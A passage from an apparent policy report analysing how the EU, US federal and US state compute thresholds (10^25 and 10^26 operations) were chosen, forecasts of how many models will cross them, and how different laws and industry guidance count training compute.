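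The AI Act describes the models it targets but does not explain why the threshold is 10^25. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler conclude that the EU meant to cover models at the current frontier and above it. A threshold at half the estimate of GPT-4's training compute fits that aim, because it covers GPT-4 and leaves some room for error. But the article containing the presumption names no model and shows no calculation, so the connection to GPT-4 is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

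The US order required developers to give notice of the next generation of models, while the EU wanted to impose duties on developers of the current one. US and EU policymakers could therefore have chosen figures ten times apart even if they agreed on how much compute GPT-4 used.

### How 10^26 entered state law

When State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, its definition of a covered model included a figure of 10^26 operations but no cost test. The legislature added the $100 million cost test before passing the bill. The bill's findings, in AGORA's copy, stress that AI innovation and computing power should remain accessible to academic researchers and start-ups. A cost test serves that aim more directly than a compute figure.

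At Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, the cost test was harder to meet than the compute test. The reverse would have been true only at prices above about $2.57. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have automatically raised the effective threshold from 1.4 × 10^26 operations to 2.9 × 10^26 when a dollar bought twice as much computing, and to 5.7 × 10^26 when it bought four times as much. This would have happened even if no official knew how much compute developers were using. But how fast the threshold rose would have depended on the price of computing, not on what the models could do.

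The cost test would also have made it harder to correct a threshold that was too high. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure but not lowered the $100 million minimum. At $1.80 an hour, lowering the compute figure to 10^25 would not have brought any more models under the bill, because the cost test would still have excluded every run below 1.4 × 10^26. In the bill's separate test for fine-tuned models, the compute figure would initially have determined which models were covered, because fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million at that price, well above the $10 million minimum.

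California kept 10^26 in SB 53 but dropped the cost test. In its July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the figure was ten times the EU's threshold and matched the one in SB 1047, but did not derive it. Wiener came closer to giving a reason in his statement to the committee, which describes the companies above the threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That spending suggests they can afford to comply, but it does not show that danger begins at 10^26.

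*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, had given the legislature more general advice, which was to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to prevent misuse of a particular capability, for example, test results for that capability may be a better basis than compute. The report cited the AI Act as a flexible model, since it combines its 10^25 presumption with other criteria. The committee listed the report, the AI Act and SB 1047 as sources for the bill's scope, but only SB 1047 used the same number.

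The committee did explain the revenue test when it proposed a $100 million minimum in July, saying the aim was to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the minimum was $500 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Another change on that list made the compute figure more important. Under the July draft, a company that had trained a single model above 10^26 had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it released. The enacted law requires a report only for models that are themselves above the threshold. Anthropic's co-founder said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the July draft, those models would also have needed reports if Anthropic had trained even one model above the threshold.

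New York and Illinois then adopted the same figure, though its significance had changed since 2023. When President Biden signed his order that year, 10^26 exceeded the training compute of every known model, but in May 2026 CSIS counted three models above it. Copying an old threshold does not preserve its original calibration, because the models have changed.

### If the GPT-4 estimate was wrong

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 operations, falls between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. GPT-4 would still fall between them if it had used half the estimate (1.05 × 10^25, only 5% above the EU threshold) or three times the estimate (6.3 × 10^25).

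An error in the GPT-4 estimate would also not have changed the compute estimates for most other models. The exception is Inflection-2.5, because its developer described its compute only as 40% of GPT-4's. Inflection-2.5 would have used 4.2 × 10^24 operations if GPT-4 used half the estimate, and 2.5 × 10^25 if GPT-4 used three times the estimate, so it could fall on either side of the EU threshold of 10^25.

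A wrong estimate could have had a larger effect by leading the EU to choose a different threshold. Setting the threshold at about half of GPT-4's estimated compute reproduces the EU's figure, though no record shows that the negotiators followed this rule. The rule would have given about 5 × 10^24 if the true value was half the estimate, and about 3 × 10^25 if it was three times the estimate. The table applies these alternative thresholds to six models from 2023 and 2024.

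| Model | Training compute | Threshold of 5 × 10^24 | Actual threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Below |
| Llama 3 model used in Epoch's test | 6.3 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| Inflection-2 | About 10^25 | Above | At or just above | Below |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 (estimate) | Above | Above | Above |
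| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Above |

Three of the six models would be classified differently under one of the two alternative thresholds. With the lower threshold, Meta and Alibaba would have had duties for models that the Act's presumption doesn't cover. With the higher one, the presumption would not have covered Inflection AI's Inflection-2. It might not have covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet either, because that model's compute estimate is only 20% above 3 × 10^25 and such estimates are typically off by a factor of about two.

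The estimate of GPT-4's training compute mattered less for the American threshold, at least at first. A rule of "about five times GPT-4" would have given 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26, depending on the estimate, and all six models are below both. The choice of estimate would have begun to matter in 2025 with GPT-4.5, for which public estimates range from 6.4 × 10^25 to about 6 × 10^26.

### Whether lawmakers can calibrate without public figures

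Some of this history supports the view that lawmakers cannot calibrate a compute threshold while developers keep their figures secret. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To calibrate a threshold, a lawmaker must decide which models it should cover.
2. To turn that decision into a number, the lawmaker must know how much compute those models used, and how much was used by the models it should leave out.
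3. Most leading developers do not publish this information.
4. Lawmakers have no other source that is accurate enough.
5. Therefore, lawmakers cannot calibrate the threshold.

Lawmakers need to know which models they want to cover, but they can identify them without a compute threshold. Before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day and acknowledged that this included the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. California had a threshold but no clear list of models. Even if compute figures had been public, its legislators would still have had to decide which models to cover.

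To set a threshold, regulators need to know how much compute existing models used, but that may not be enough. Heim and Koessler say that a threshold should reflect what a model can do after fine-tuning and other improvements, which can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest that regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for better techniques in future. The size of that margin depends on a forecast of those techniques, which can't be obtained from developers' records of past training runs.

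The third step is broadly true, although Meta and Inflection AI had reported figures for some of their models. The fourth is the weakest, though one could reply that a round number only needs the right order of magnitude. Heim and Koessler's categories are that broad. In 2024 they placed models at the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and those above it between 10^26 and 10^27. They also put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error by a factor of two equals six months of growth, and an error by a factor of three equals less than ten months. For a threshold aimed at the next generation of models, such an error mainly changes when the first model reaches it.

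This reply works well for the 2023 order but less well for the AI Act. The EU threshold fell within the range of compute used to train existing models, so a factor of two or three decided whether particular companies had duties. The EU limited the harm from a misplaced threshold by letting providers contest the presumption and letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The state laws have neither mechanism, so an error in their thresholds lasts until the legislature amends the definition.

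Another reply is that officials may have learned compute figures in private briefings. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed voluntary safety commitments with the White House in July 2023, and Google sent its views to the EU negotiators. But this contact is not evidence that anyone shared compute figures, and a company that opposed a compute threshold had little reason to help officials choose one. The US government also seems to have lacked a regular source of this information, since it had to use the executive order to make companies report their largest training runs. The reporting duty began at 10^26, so companies did not have to report the compute used for GPT-4 or any other model below that level.

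The evidence that legislators knew confidential figures is even weaker in California. The committee's published analyses rely on public reports and earlier laws, and both analyses at one point describe a compute threshold as a number of operations per second. Legislators did not need confidential figures to reuse the number from SB 1047.

The argument therefore holds only for precise thresholds. Without public figures, lawmakers could still set a threshold above a whole generation of models, as the 2023 order did, but they could not reliably set one between models whose compute differed by a factor of two or three. Private figures might have allowed lawmakers in Washington or Brussels to be more precise, but outsiders could not have checked the result, and the states that later adopted 10^26 would not have had the information behind the number.

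## Forecasts of how many models will cross a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as long as training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (April 2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) both forecast that the number of models above 10^26 operations would reach about 80 in 2028. By May 2026, CSIS could find only three. Developers may have trained others without publishing enough for outsiders to notice, or they may have trained fewer than forecast.

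### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning use Epoch's records of notable models from 2017 to 2023 to make projections for 2024 to 2028. They estimate how much compute the industry will use for training each year, based on assumptions about investment. They then divide that total among models of different sizes, assuming that the split between a few very large training runs and many smaller ones will stay much as it was in the past. The forecast for each year is the number of models in the resulting distribution whose training compute is above a given threshold.

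"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For 10^26, the median is 81 and the 90% range is 45 to 148. The paper also forecasts that more models will cross these thresholds each year than the year before.

As a simplified example, suppose developers release 20 models a year, with training compute spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between the largest run and one a hundredth of its size. In the first year, the largest run is exactly at the threshold, so no model exceeds it. If the largest run then grows fivefold a year, about seven new models exceed the threshold in the second year, 14 in the third and all 20 in the fourth. The count rises even though the number of releases stays the same, because the whole range of training compute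 moves above the fixed threshold.

In the same example, the number of models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute stays at ten a year. Kumar and Manning's forecast is similarly stable, with a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028.

### Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI first estimated the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying hardware cost, computing power per dollar and run length. In the median scenario, spending on the largest run triples each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold, and run length starts at 100 days and grows about 13% a year. Together, these give compute growth of about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 4.6-fold that the scenario is meant to continue.

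Epoch then used the distribution since 2010 to estimate how far below the largest run the other models would fall, and drew random samples to count the models above each threshold. It also modeled two scenarios, one in which investment stalls and one in which it booms.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
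| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch first assumed $300 billion of hardware in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but reduced both because training would have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity. Even after that cut, the aggressive scenario needs around 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, compared with about 11 gigawatts for all the world's AI data centres in 2024. Epoch calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

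Setting the threshold ten times higher would have kept the number of models above it low only briefly. In the median scenario, the first model exceeds 10^27 about a year after the first exceeds 10^26, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 by 2030.

The median forecasts for 10^26 are similar. Epoch expects 80 models by 2028, apparently meaning the start of the year, and Kumar and Manning expect 81 by the end of that year. The similarity is weak confirmation because both forecasts rely on the same database. The forecasts differ more on how many models will be close to the largest run. Epoch's median of 11 in 2030 assumes growth of 11% a year, which implies six or seven in 2025, about half of Kumar and Manning's figure.

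When Epoch AI varied the inputs to its forecast one at a time, the number of models near the largest training run strongly affected the early counts of models above 10^26 FLOP. This input hardly affected the 2030 count, because by then 10^26 FLOP would be far below the largest run and the total number of models would matter more. The early forecasts therefore depend most on the compute of leading models, which developers seldom publish.

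### What the published counts include

Epoch AI's latest published list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, and Epoch AI cannot rule out another 22 models. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, although Epoch AI was still updating its database files on 24 November 2026.

Epoch rates the estimates for nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure.

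To find these models, Epoch AI reviewed the releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware. It then searched leaderboards for models from other developers that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. This filter was sensible when such scores required a large training run, but it becomes less useful as better training methods allow smaller runs to reach them.

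Tech Jack Solutions published two conflicting totals in spring 2026. In April, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reported 12 models. In May, *The 44x Problem* reported more than 30 and considered whether new releases or revised estimates explained the jump over twelve days. There was probably no jump, since the larger number matches a sentence in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* that dates the count of "over 30" to June 2025.

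The smaller number is harder to trace. Tech Jack Solutions attributes it to an Epoch report from April 2026, but it cannot be a full count of models if Epoch had already identified 33 by mid-2025. Those 33 models come from 12 developers, so the April article may have mistaken a count of developers for a count of models. The May article also claims that training compute grows 44-fold a year, but Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.

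The June 2025 count is compatible with Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25. During 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers announced about two models a month above that threshold. At that rate, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, within the forecast range but well below the median. Reaching the median of 165 would take about three new models a month, and reaching the upper end of 306 would take between six and seven. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. If they did, that would point to a faster rate.

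The forecast for 10^26 looks worse. Epoch AI's median scenario had ten models above that threshold by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. CSIS found only three in May 2026, and seven more would have to cross the threshold by the end of the year to match even the conservative scenario.

Undisclosed models could account for some of this gap. But the Anthropic co-founder said that most of the 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold, which suggests that part of the gap is real. A forecaster who expected every release from a leading developer to exceed 10^26 by 2026 would have overestimated the number of models above the threshold.

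### Extrapolating from Grok 3

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. An outsider can extend this trend from Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which Epoch estimates used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. December 2026 is 22 months later, so the calculation is:

4.6 × 10^26 × 5^(22/12) ≈ 8.8 × 10^27

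This is nearly 10^28 operations, almost 90 times the American threshold. Epoch AI's 90% range for yearly growth is fourfold to sixfold, which would put the result between 5.8 × 10^27 and 1.2 × 10^28.

Grok 3 is a fair starting point because it was on the trend. GPT-4 came out 23 months earlier with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and fivefold yearly growth from there gives almost exactly Grok 3's figure. The next large run, Grok 4, was already below the trend, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 or so, when the trend would have reached about 9 × 10^26 by July 2025. Grok 4 was still the largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, and the extrapolated figure for December 2026 is almost 18 times its estimate.

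A secret run of 8.8 × 10^27 operations would have been possible but difficult. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's dashboard, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take it about 170 days. To finish by December, the run would have had to start in June, when the site may have been smaller. Using 8-bit arithmetic or several data centres would have shortened it.

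The supply of chips also makes fivefold growth hard to sustain. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Longer training runs can make up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year, which combined with the growth in chips gives about 3.5-fold growth a year. To grow faster than that, the largest run would have to take a rising share of the world's chips or use them more efficiently. Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and that developers will reach this limit around 2027.

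Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, was more optimistic. It argued that growth could continue to the end of the decade, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models in 2025. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons the trend might change. But Epoch AI's median projection put the first model above 10^28 in 2028, and only its aggressive scenario put it in 2027. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 3 to December 2026 therefore gives a higher figure than Epoch AI's own forecast.

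### Models missing from the trend

Epoch AI measures the fivefold trend among frontier models, which it defines as those that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. A new flagship trained with less compute than the current five largest isn't in the sample, so it doesn't lower the trend line. The measured growth rate could therefore stay about the same even if most developers moved to smaller runs.

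The best-known models in early 2025 already differed widely in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month as Grok 3, used 3.4 × 10^25 operations, less than a thirteenth of Grok 3's figure. Its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier, is 3.6 × 10^25, so Anthropic apparently improved its mid-sized model without a larger training run. The estimates for OpenAI's models rise from 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 to 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, released 14 months later. This is a 1.8-fold increase, whereas the fivefold annual trend would give a 6.5-fold one. All of these estimates except Grok 3's are low-precision, but an error of a factor of two would not close the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3.

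Treating the largest runs as typical was more reasonable in the past. In an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year for notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models within leading companies. Each leading company's biggest models were then growing about as fast as the biggest models overall.

Missing figures also affect the fit. Epoch AI's database had 70 notable base models for 2023, but compute figures for only 44 of them. The number of models with figures has fallen slightly since 2021, which Epoch attributes mostly to gaps in the data, partly because leading developers publish less. When Epoch extrapolated both series to 2030, it got 155 models a year including those without figures and 140 excluding them, a small difference compared with the range between its scenarios.

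That test shows that missing figures have little effect on the projected number of models, but it does not identify which models are missing. Suppose five companies release flagships in the same year, four trained with about 8 × 10^25 operations and one with 6 × 10^26. If only the fifth company discloses details of its hardware, the database gains one estimate of 6 × 10^26, and an analyst may conclude that a typical flagship is well above the American threshold, even though four of the five are below it. If the company with the largest run withholds those details instead, the analyst will underestimate the frontier.

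Both kinds of error are possible because some developers disclose far more than others. A chart in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses different colours for compute figures reported by developers and those estimated by Epoch, which helps readers judge how far to trust each point. The chart omits models with no compute figure, so readers cannot see how many recent ones are missing.

Epoch's projections did well when Epoch tested them against past data, even over five years. But those tests covered years when developers disclosed more. Fewer disclosures make it harder to forecast the number of models and to check the forecast afterwards.

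### Whether better models still need larger runs

The forecasts assume that developers will keep spending their growing budgets on larger training runs. Growth in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, makes this less certain. According to Epoch AI, estimates of this growth range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a doubling every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold a year. The table applies these rates to a model that originally needed 10^26 operations.

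| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same capability after two years | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

At the slowest estimated rate, a developer would need almost four years to match the original model with a run below the EU threshold, compared with less than a year and a half at the fastest. How long a lawmaker can expect a threshold to keep covering a given level of capability therefore depends heavily on which estimate they use.

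Prices are a more recent but less direct sign of efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the cost of using a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this, since Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Smaller models, better software for running models, and lower profit margins probably explain some of the rest. The price figures therefore support the view that developers need less compute for the same results, but they do not measure the reduction in training compute.

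More efficient training could raise or lower the number of models above a threshold. A developer that can match last year's model with a third of the compute might train a smaller model and save the money, or train an even larger one because each dollar now yields more. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its projections because it found little evidence of how progress affects investment.

Reinforcement learning, which reasoning models rely on heavily, has also weakened the link between a new flagship model and a larger training run. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning have gained six points a year. GPT-5 very likely improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Capabilities have kept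 rising since Grok 4, although outsiders have found no larger run. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Pre-training still seems to matter. OpenAI's pre-training loss fell unusually fast in 2026, and larger runs may be part of the reason.

Reinforcement learning may also push models over a threshold as its share of training grows. If a model uses 5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1% of that for reinforcement learning, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only about 9%, to 5.5 × 10^25. Another tenfold increase brings the total to 10^26, and a third brings it to 5.5 × 10^26. A developer can therefore improve its models this way for a while with little extra compute, but further gains soon require very large runs.

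The forecasts can undercount models above the threshold because they treat later training as part of the base model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. That made sense when later training used little compute. A developer could now take one base model below 10^26 FLOP and produce several versions above it through reinforcement learning, and a forecast of base models would include none of them.

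Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by using more compute for each answer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. Chips running agents cannot be used for training at the same time, so this demand could slow the growth of training runs. In May 2025, Epoch AI called the effect of such use on training compute an open question and left it out of its model.

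## What counts as training compute under each law

The state laws, the European guidelines and the industry's own guidance differ on which operations count toward training compute. A developer can therefore know every figure behind its model and still be unsure whether the model is above a legal threshold.

Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model.

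| What the company counts | Total | Position relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.7 × 10^26 | Below |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10^26 | Below |
| Pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Above |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. They therefore often resemble the lowest total. A narrow reading of the state laws gives the middle total, and the European Commission's counting method gives the highest. All three exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. A model with a tenth of the compute would have totals of 7 × 10^24, 9 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25, which would raise the same problem in Europe because only the highest exceeds the threshold.

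### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that it applies to an earlier foundation model. The legal database Counsel Stack showed the same wording in May 2026.

New York's amended RAISE Act counts training compute the same way as California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Unlike California's law, it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York and exempts universities' academic research. The version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed repeats California's counting clause, and Latham & Watkins describe the signed act in the same terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026),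 a bill drafted in July, has almost the same clause but refers to a "substantial" modification instead of a "material" one.

None of these clauses mentions synthetic data, but California's could still cover it. The clause lists what the total "shall include", which need not be everything, and the definition refers to the computing power used to train the model, which arguably includes the computing power used to generate the text it learns from. A developer could respond that California left synthetic data out on purpose, since the EU had already named synthetic data generation in the AI Act. The argument for counting synthetic data is stronger when a company generates it for one model than when it uses the same data for many.

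### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are much more detailed. They do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission published these, which may be an error or a reference to a newer version. The Commission's page still listed the 2025 text in May 2026.

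The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles, this includes activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission generalizes this, saying that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They can leave out purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating the model or testing it for weaknesses.

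For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A provider can therefore leave out the compute used to generate data when checking whether its model has passed 10^23 operations, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but must include it when checking the same model against the 10^25 threshold.

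Providers may calculate training compute by either of the methods that outsiders use, multiplying parameters by data or chips by time. The result of the second method can depend heavily on the assumed utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations at the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%. At the 35% implied by Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the same hours would give 4.6 × 10^23. Providers can measure their own utilisation, so they have less need to guess.

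The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This allows for the difficulty of estimating compute before training ends. A model that actually used 1.05 × 10^25 operations could have an acceptable estimate as low as 8.1 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. With this margin, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. The margin covers honest errors, but a provider that knows its total can't use it to choose a lower number. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

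### Industry guidance and its critics

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, published recommendations on measuring training compute before the Commission did. Its *Issue Brief* favours simple rules that exclude work not reflected in the final model. Under its recommendations, developers may also use approximations, such as ignoring minor parts of a model's architecture, if together these change the total by less than 5%.

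Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that several of the Forum's exclusions would let developers hide large parts of their work. They worry that a developer with a reason to report a low total will move work into whatever category the rules leave out. They want developers to count all the compute used in developing the final system, except for free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society.

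| Item | State laws | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Not named | Counted, including discarded samples | Not named | Counted |
| Attempts generated during reinforcement learning | Not named separately | Not named, but probably counted | Not named | Counted |
| Abandoned versions | Not named | Excluded if people only learned lessons from them | Excluded | Counted |
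| Training a teacher model | Not named | Excluded | Not named | Counted |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not named | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| Fine-tuning only to reduce risk | Counted as fine-tuning | Counted, because it updates parameters | Not named | Excluded |

Casper and colleagues propose excluding safety work from the compute count, which would remove a small incentive under the other rules to skip safety training. Under SB 53, for example, a developer at 9.9 × 10^25 operations could cross the threshold by training its model to refuse criminal requests. But much safety training also makes a model more useful, so a developer could label ordinary improvements as safety work. Under the proposal, developers would have to give an auditable justification for each exclusion.

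### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the computer only runs the model forward. Training on a token takes about six, because the backward pass adds two calculations per parameter, each taking two operations. One finds how changing the parameter would affect the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer.

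Generating data can still take more compute than training on it, because developers often discard most of what a model generates. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, but must count the compute for all 100. If the generating model and the trained model are the same size, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, while training takes six. The two amounts are equal when the developer keeps a third of the tokens.

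In the worked example, 1.5 × 10^25 operations is enough for a model that uses 300 billion parameters per token to generate 25 trillion tokens. If the company kept a tenth of those tokens, training a model of the same size on them would take 4.5 × 10^24 operations, which the pre-training figure already includes. A rule that excludes generation would therefore leave out more than three-quarters of the compute used to generate and train on this data.

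The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. If the company in the example published its dataset, its total under the Commission's method would fall from 1.05 × 10^26 to 0.9 × 10^26 without any change to the model. Casper and colleagues would also exclude free public resources, but they suggest counting those the developer released recently, for instance in the six months before it began work on the model.

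A company may also buy synthetic data from another developer's closed model without knowing how large that model is. Casper and colleagues would then accept a reasonable estimate based on what the company paid.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generation accounts for a quarter of the compute if the model trains on every token it generates, and 77% if it trains on only one in ten. In the worked example, the one-in-ten case means that only 4.6 × 10^24 of the 2 × 10^25 reinforcement learning operations go toward updating the model. If only parameter updates counted, pre-training and reinforcement learning would total 7.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 9 × 10^25.

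The state laws require developers to count "computing for" reinforcement learning. The most natural reading includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts at a task, since reinforcement learning cannot happen without them. The Commission's guidelines do not mention attempts either, but they do cover private synthetic data and discarded samples, which are much the same. A provider may leave out the compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores the attempts.

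### Abandoned runs, teachers and merged models

Large training runs sometimes go wrong, and developers return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Suppose a run reaches 4 × 10^25 operations before the model's performance collapses. The developer goes back to a copy saved at 3 × 10^25 and trains it for another 6.5 × 10^25. The training that led to the final model used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, but the chips performed 1.05 × 10^26 in total.

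The Frontier Model Forum would exclude the abandoned 10^25 operations because the final model contains nothing from that branch. The Commission's general rule probably would too. The state laws refer only to the "original training run", which could mean either the successful branch alone or all the computation performed. Casper and colleagues would count the abandoned operations because the developer used that compute while developing its final system.

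Their objection to excluding abandoned work is weaker for exploratory research. A company may run hundreds of small experiments that teach its staff how to train several later models, and there is no obvious way to divide the compute among those models. The Commission avoids this problem by excluding compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it. Casper and colleagues concede that some cases will remain ambiguous and propose that developers explain their choices in a report.

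Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, is a more serious gap. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the student takes 5 × 10^25. The student may inherit much of the teacher's ability, but it stays below a 10^26 threshold unless the developer counts the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole" and credit the Commission's draft guidelines with closing it. The final guidelines, however, exclude the teacher's training. A provider must still count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher.

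New York also dropped its clause on distilled models. The earlier RAISE Act covered smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The amendment replaced the whole article with one that follows California's definition, which has no such clause.

There is a reasonable case for excluding a teacher model's training compute from its student's total. If it were included, a tiny phone model could fall under the same law as the largest model in the world. Developers would also need a way to avoid counting the same operations twice. For example, Casper and colleagues criticise the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 because it omits the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 partly learned. But DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, so each model contributed to the other. Even so, excluding teachers weakens the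 link between compute and capability that thresholds rely on.

Developers can also make a new model by merging the parameters of existing ones, for example by averaging them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the new model's total includes the compute used to train all the merged parameters. Two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations each would produce a merged model of 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The total is less clear if both models began as copies of a base model that took 5 × 10^24 of those operations. Counting the base once gives 7 × 10^24, and counting it twice gives 1.2 × 10^25. Counting it once makes more sense because the developer trained it only once, but the guidelines do not address this case.

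If a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, the Forum treats it as one model and adds up all the compute. Models that are only used together in a product, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, count as separate models, each with its own total.

### Low-precision arithmetic and recomputation

Developers increasingly train with lower-precision numbers, which take up less memory and let chips work faster. The Commission and the Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and the state laws make no distinction either.

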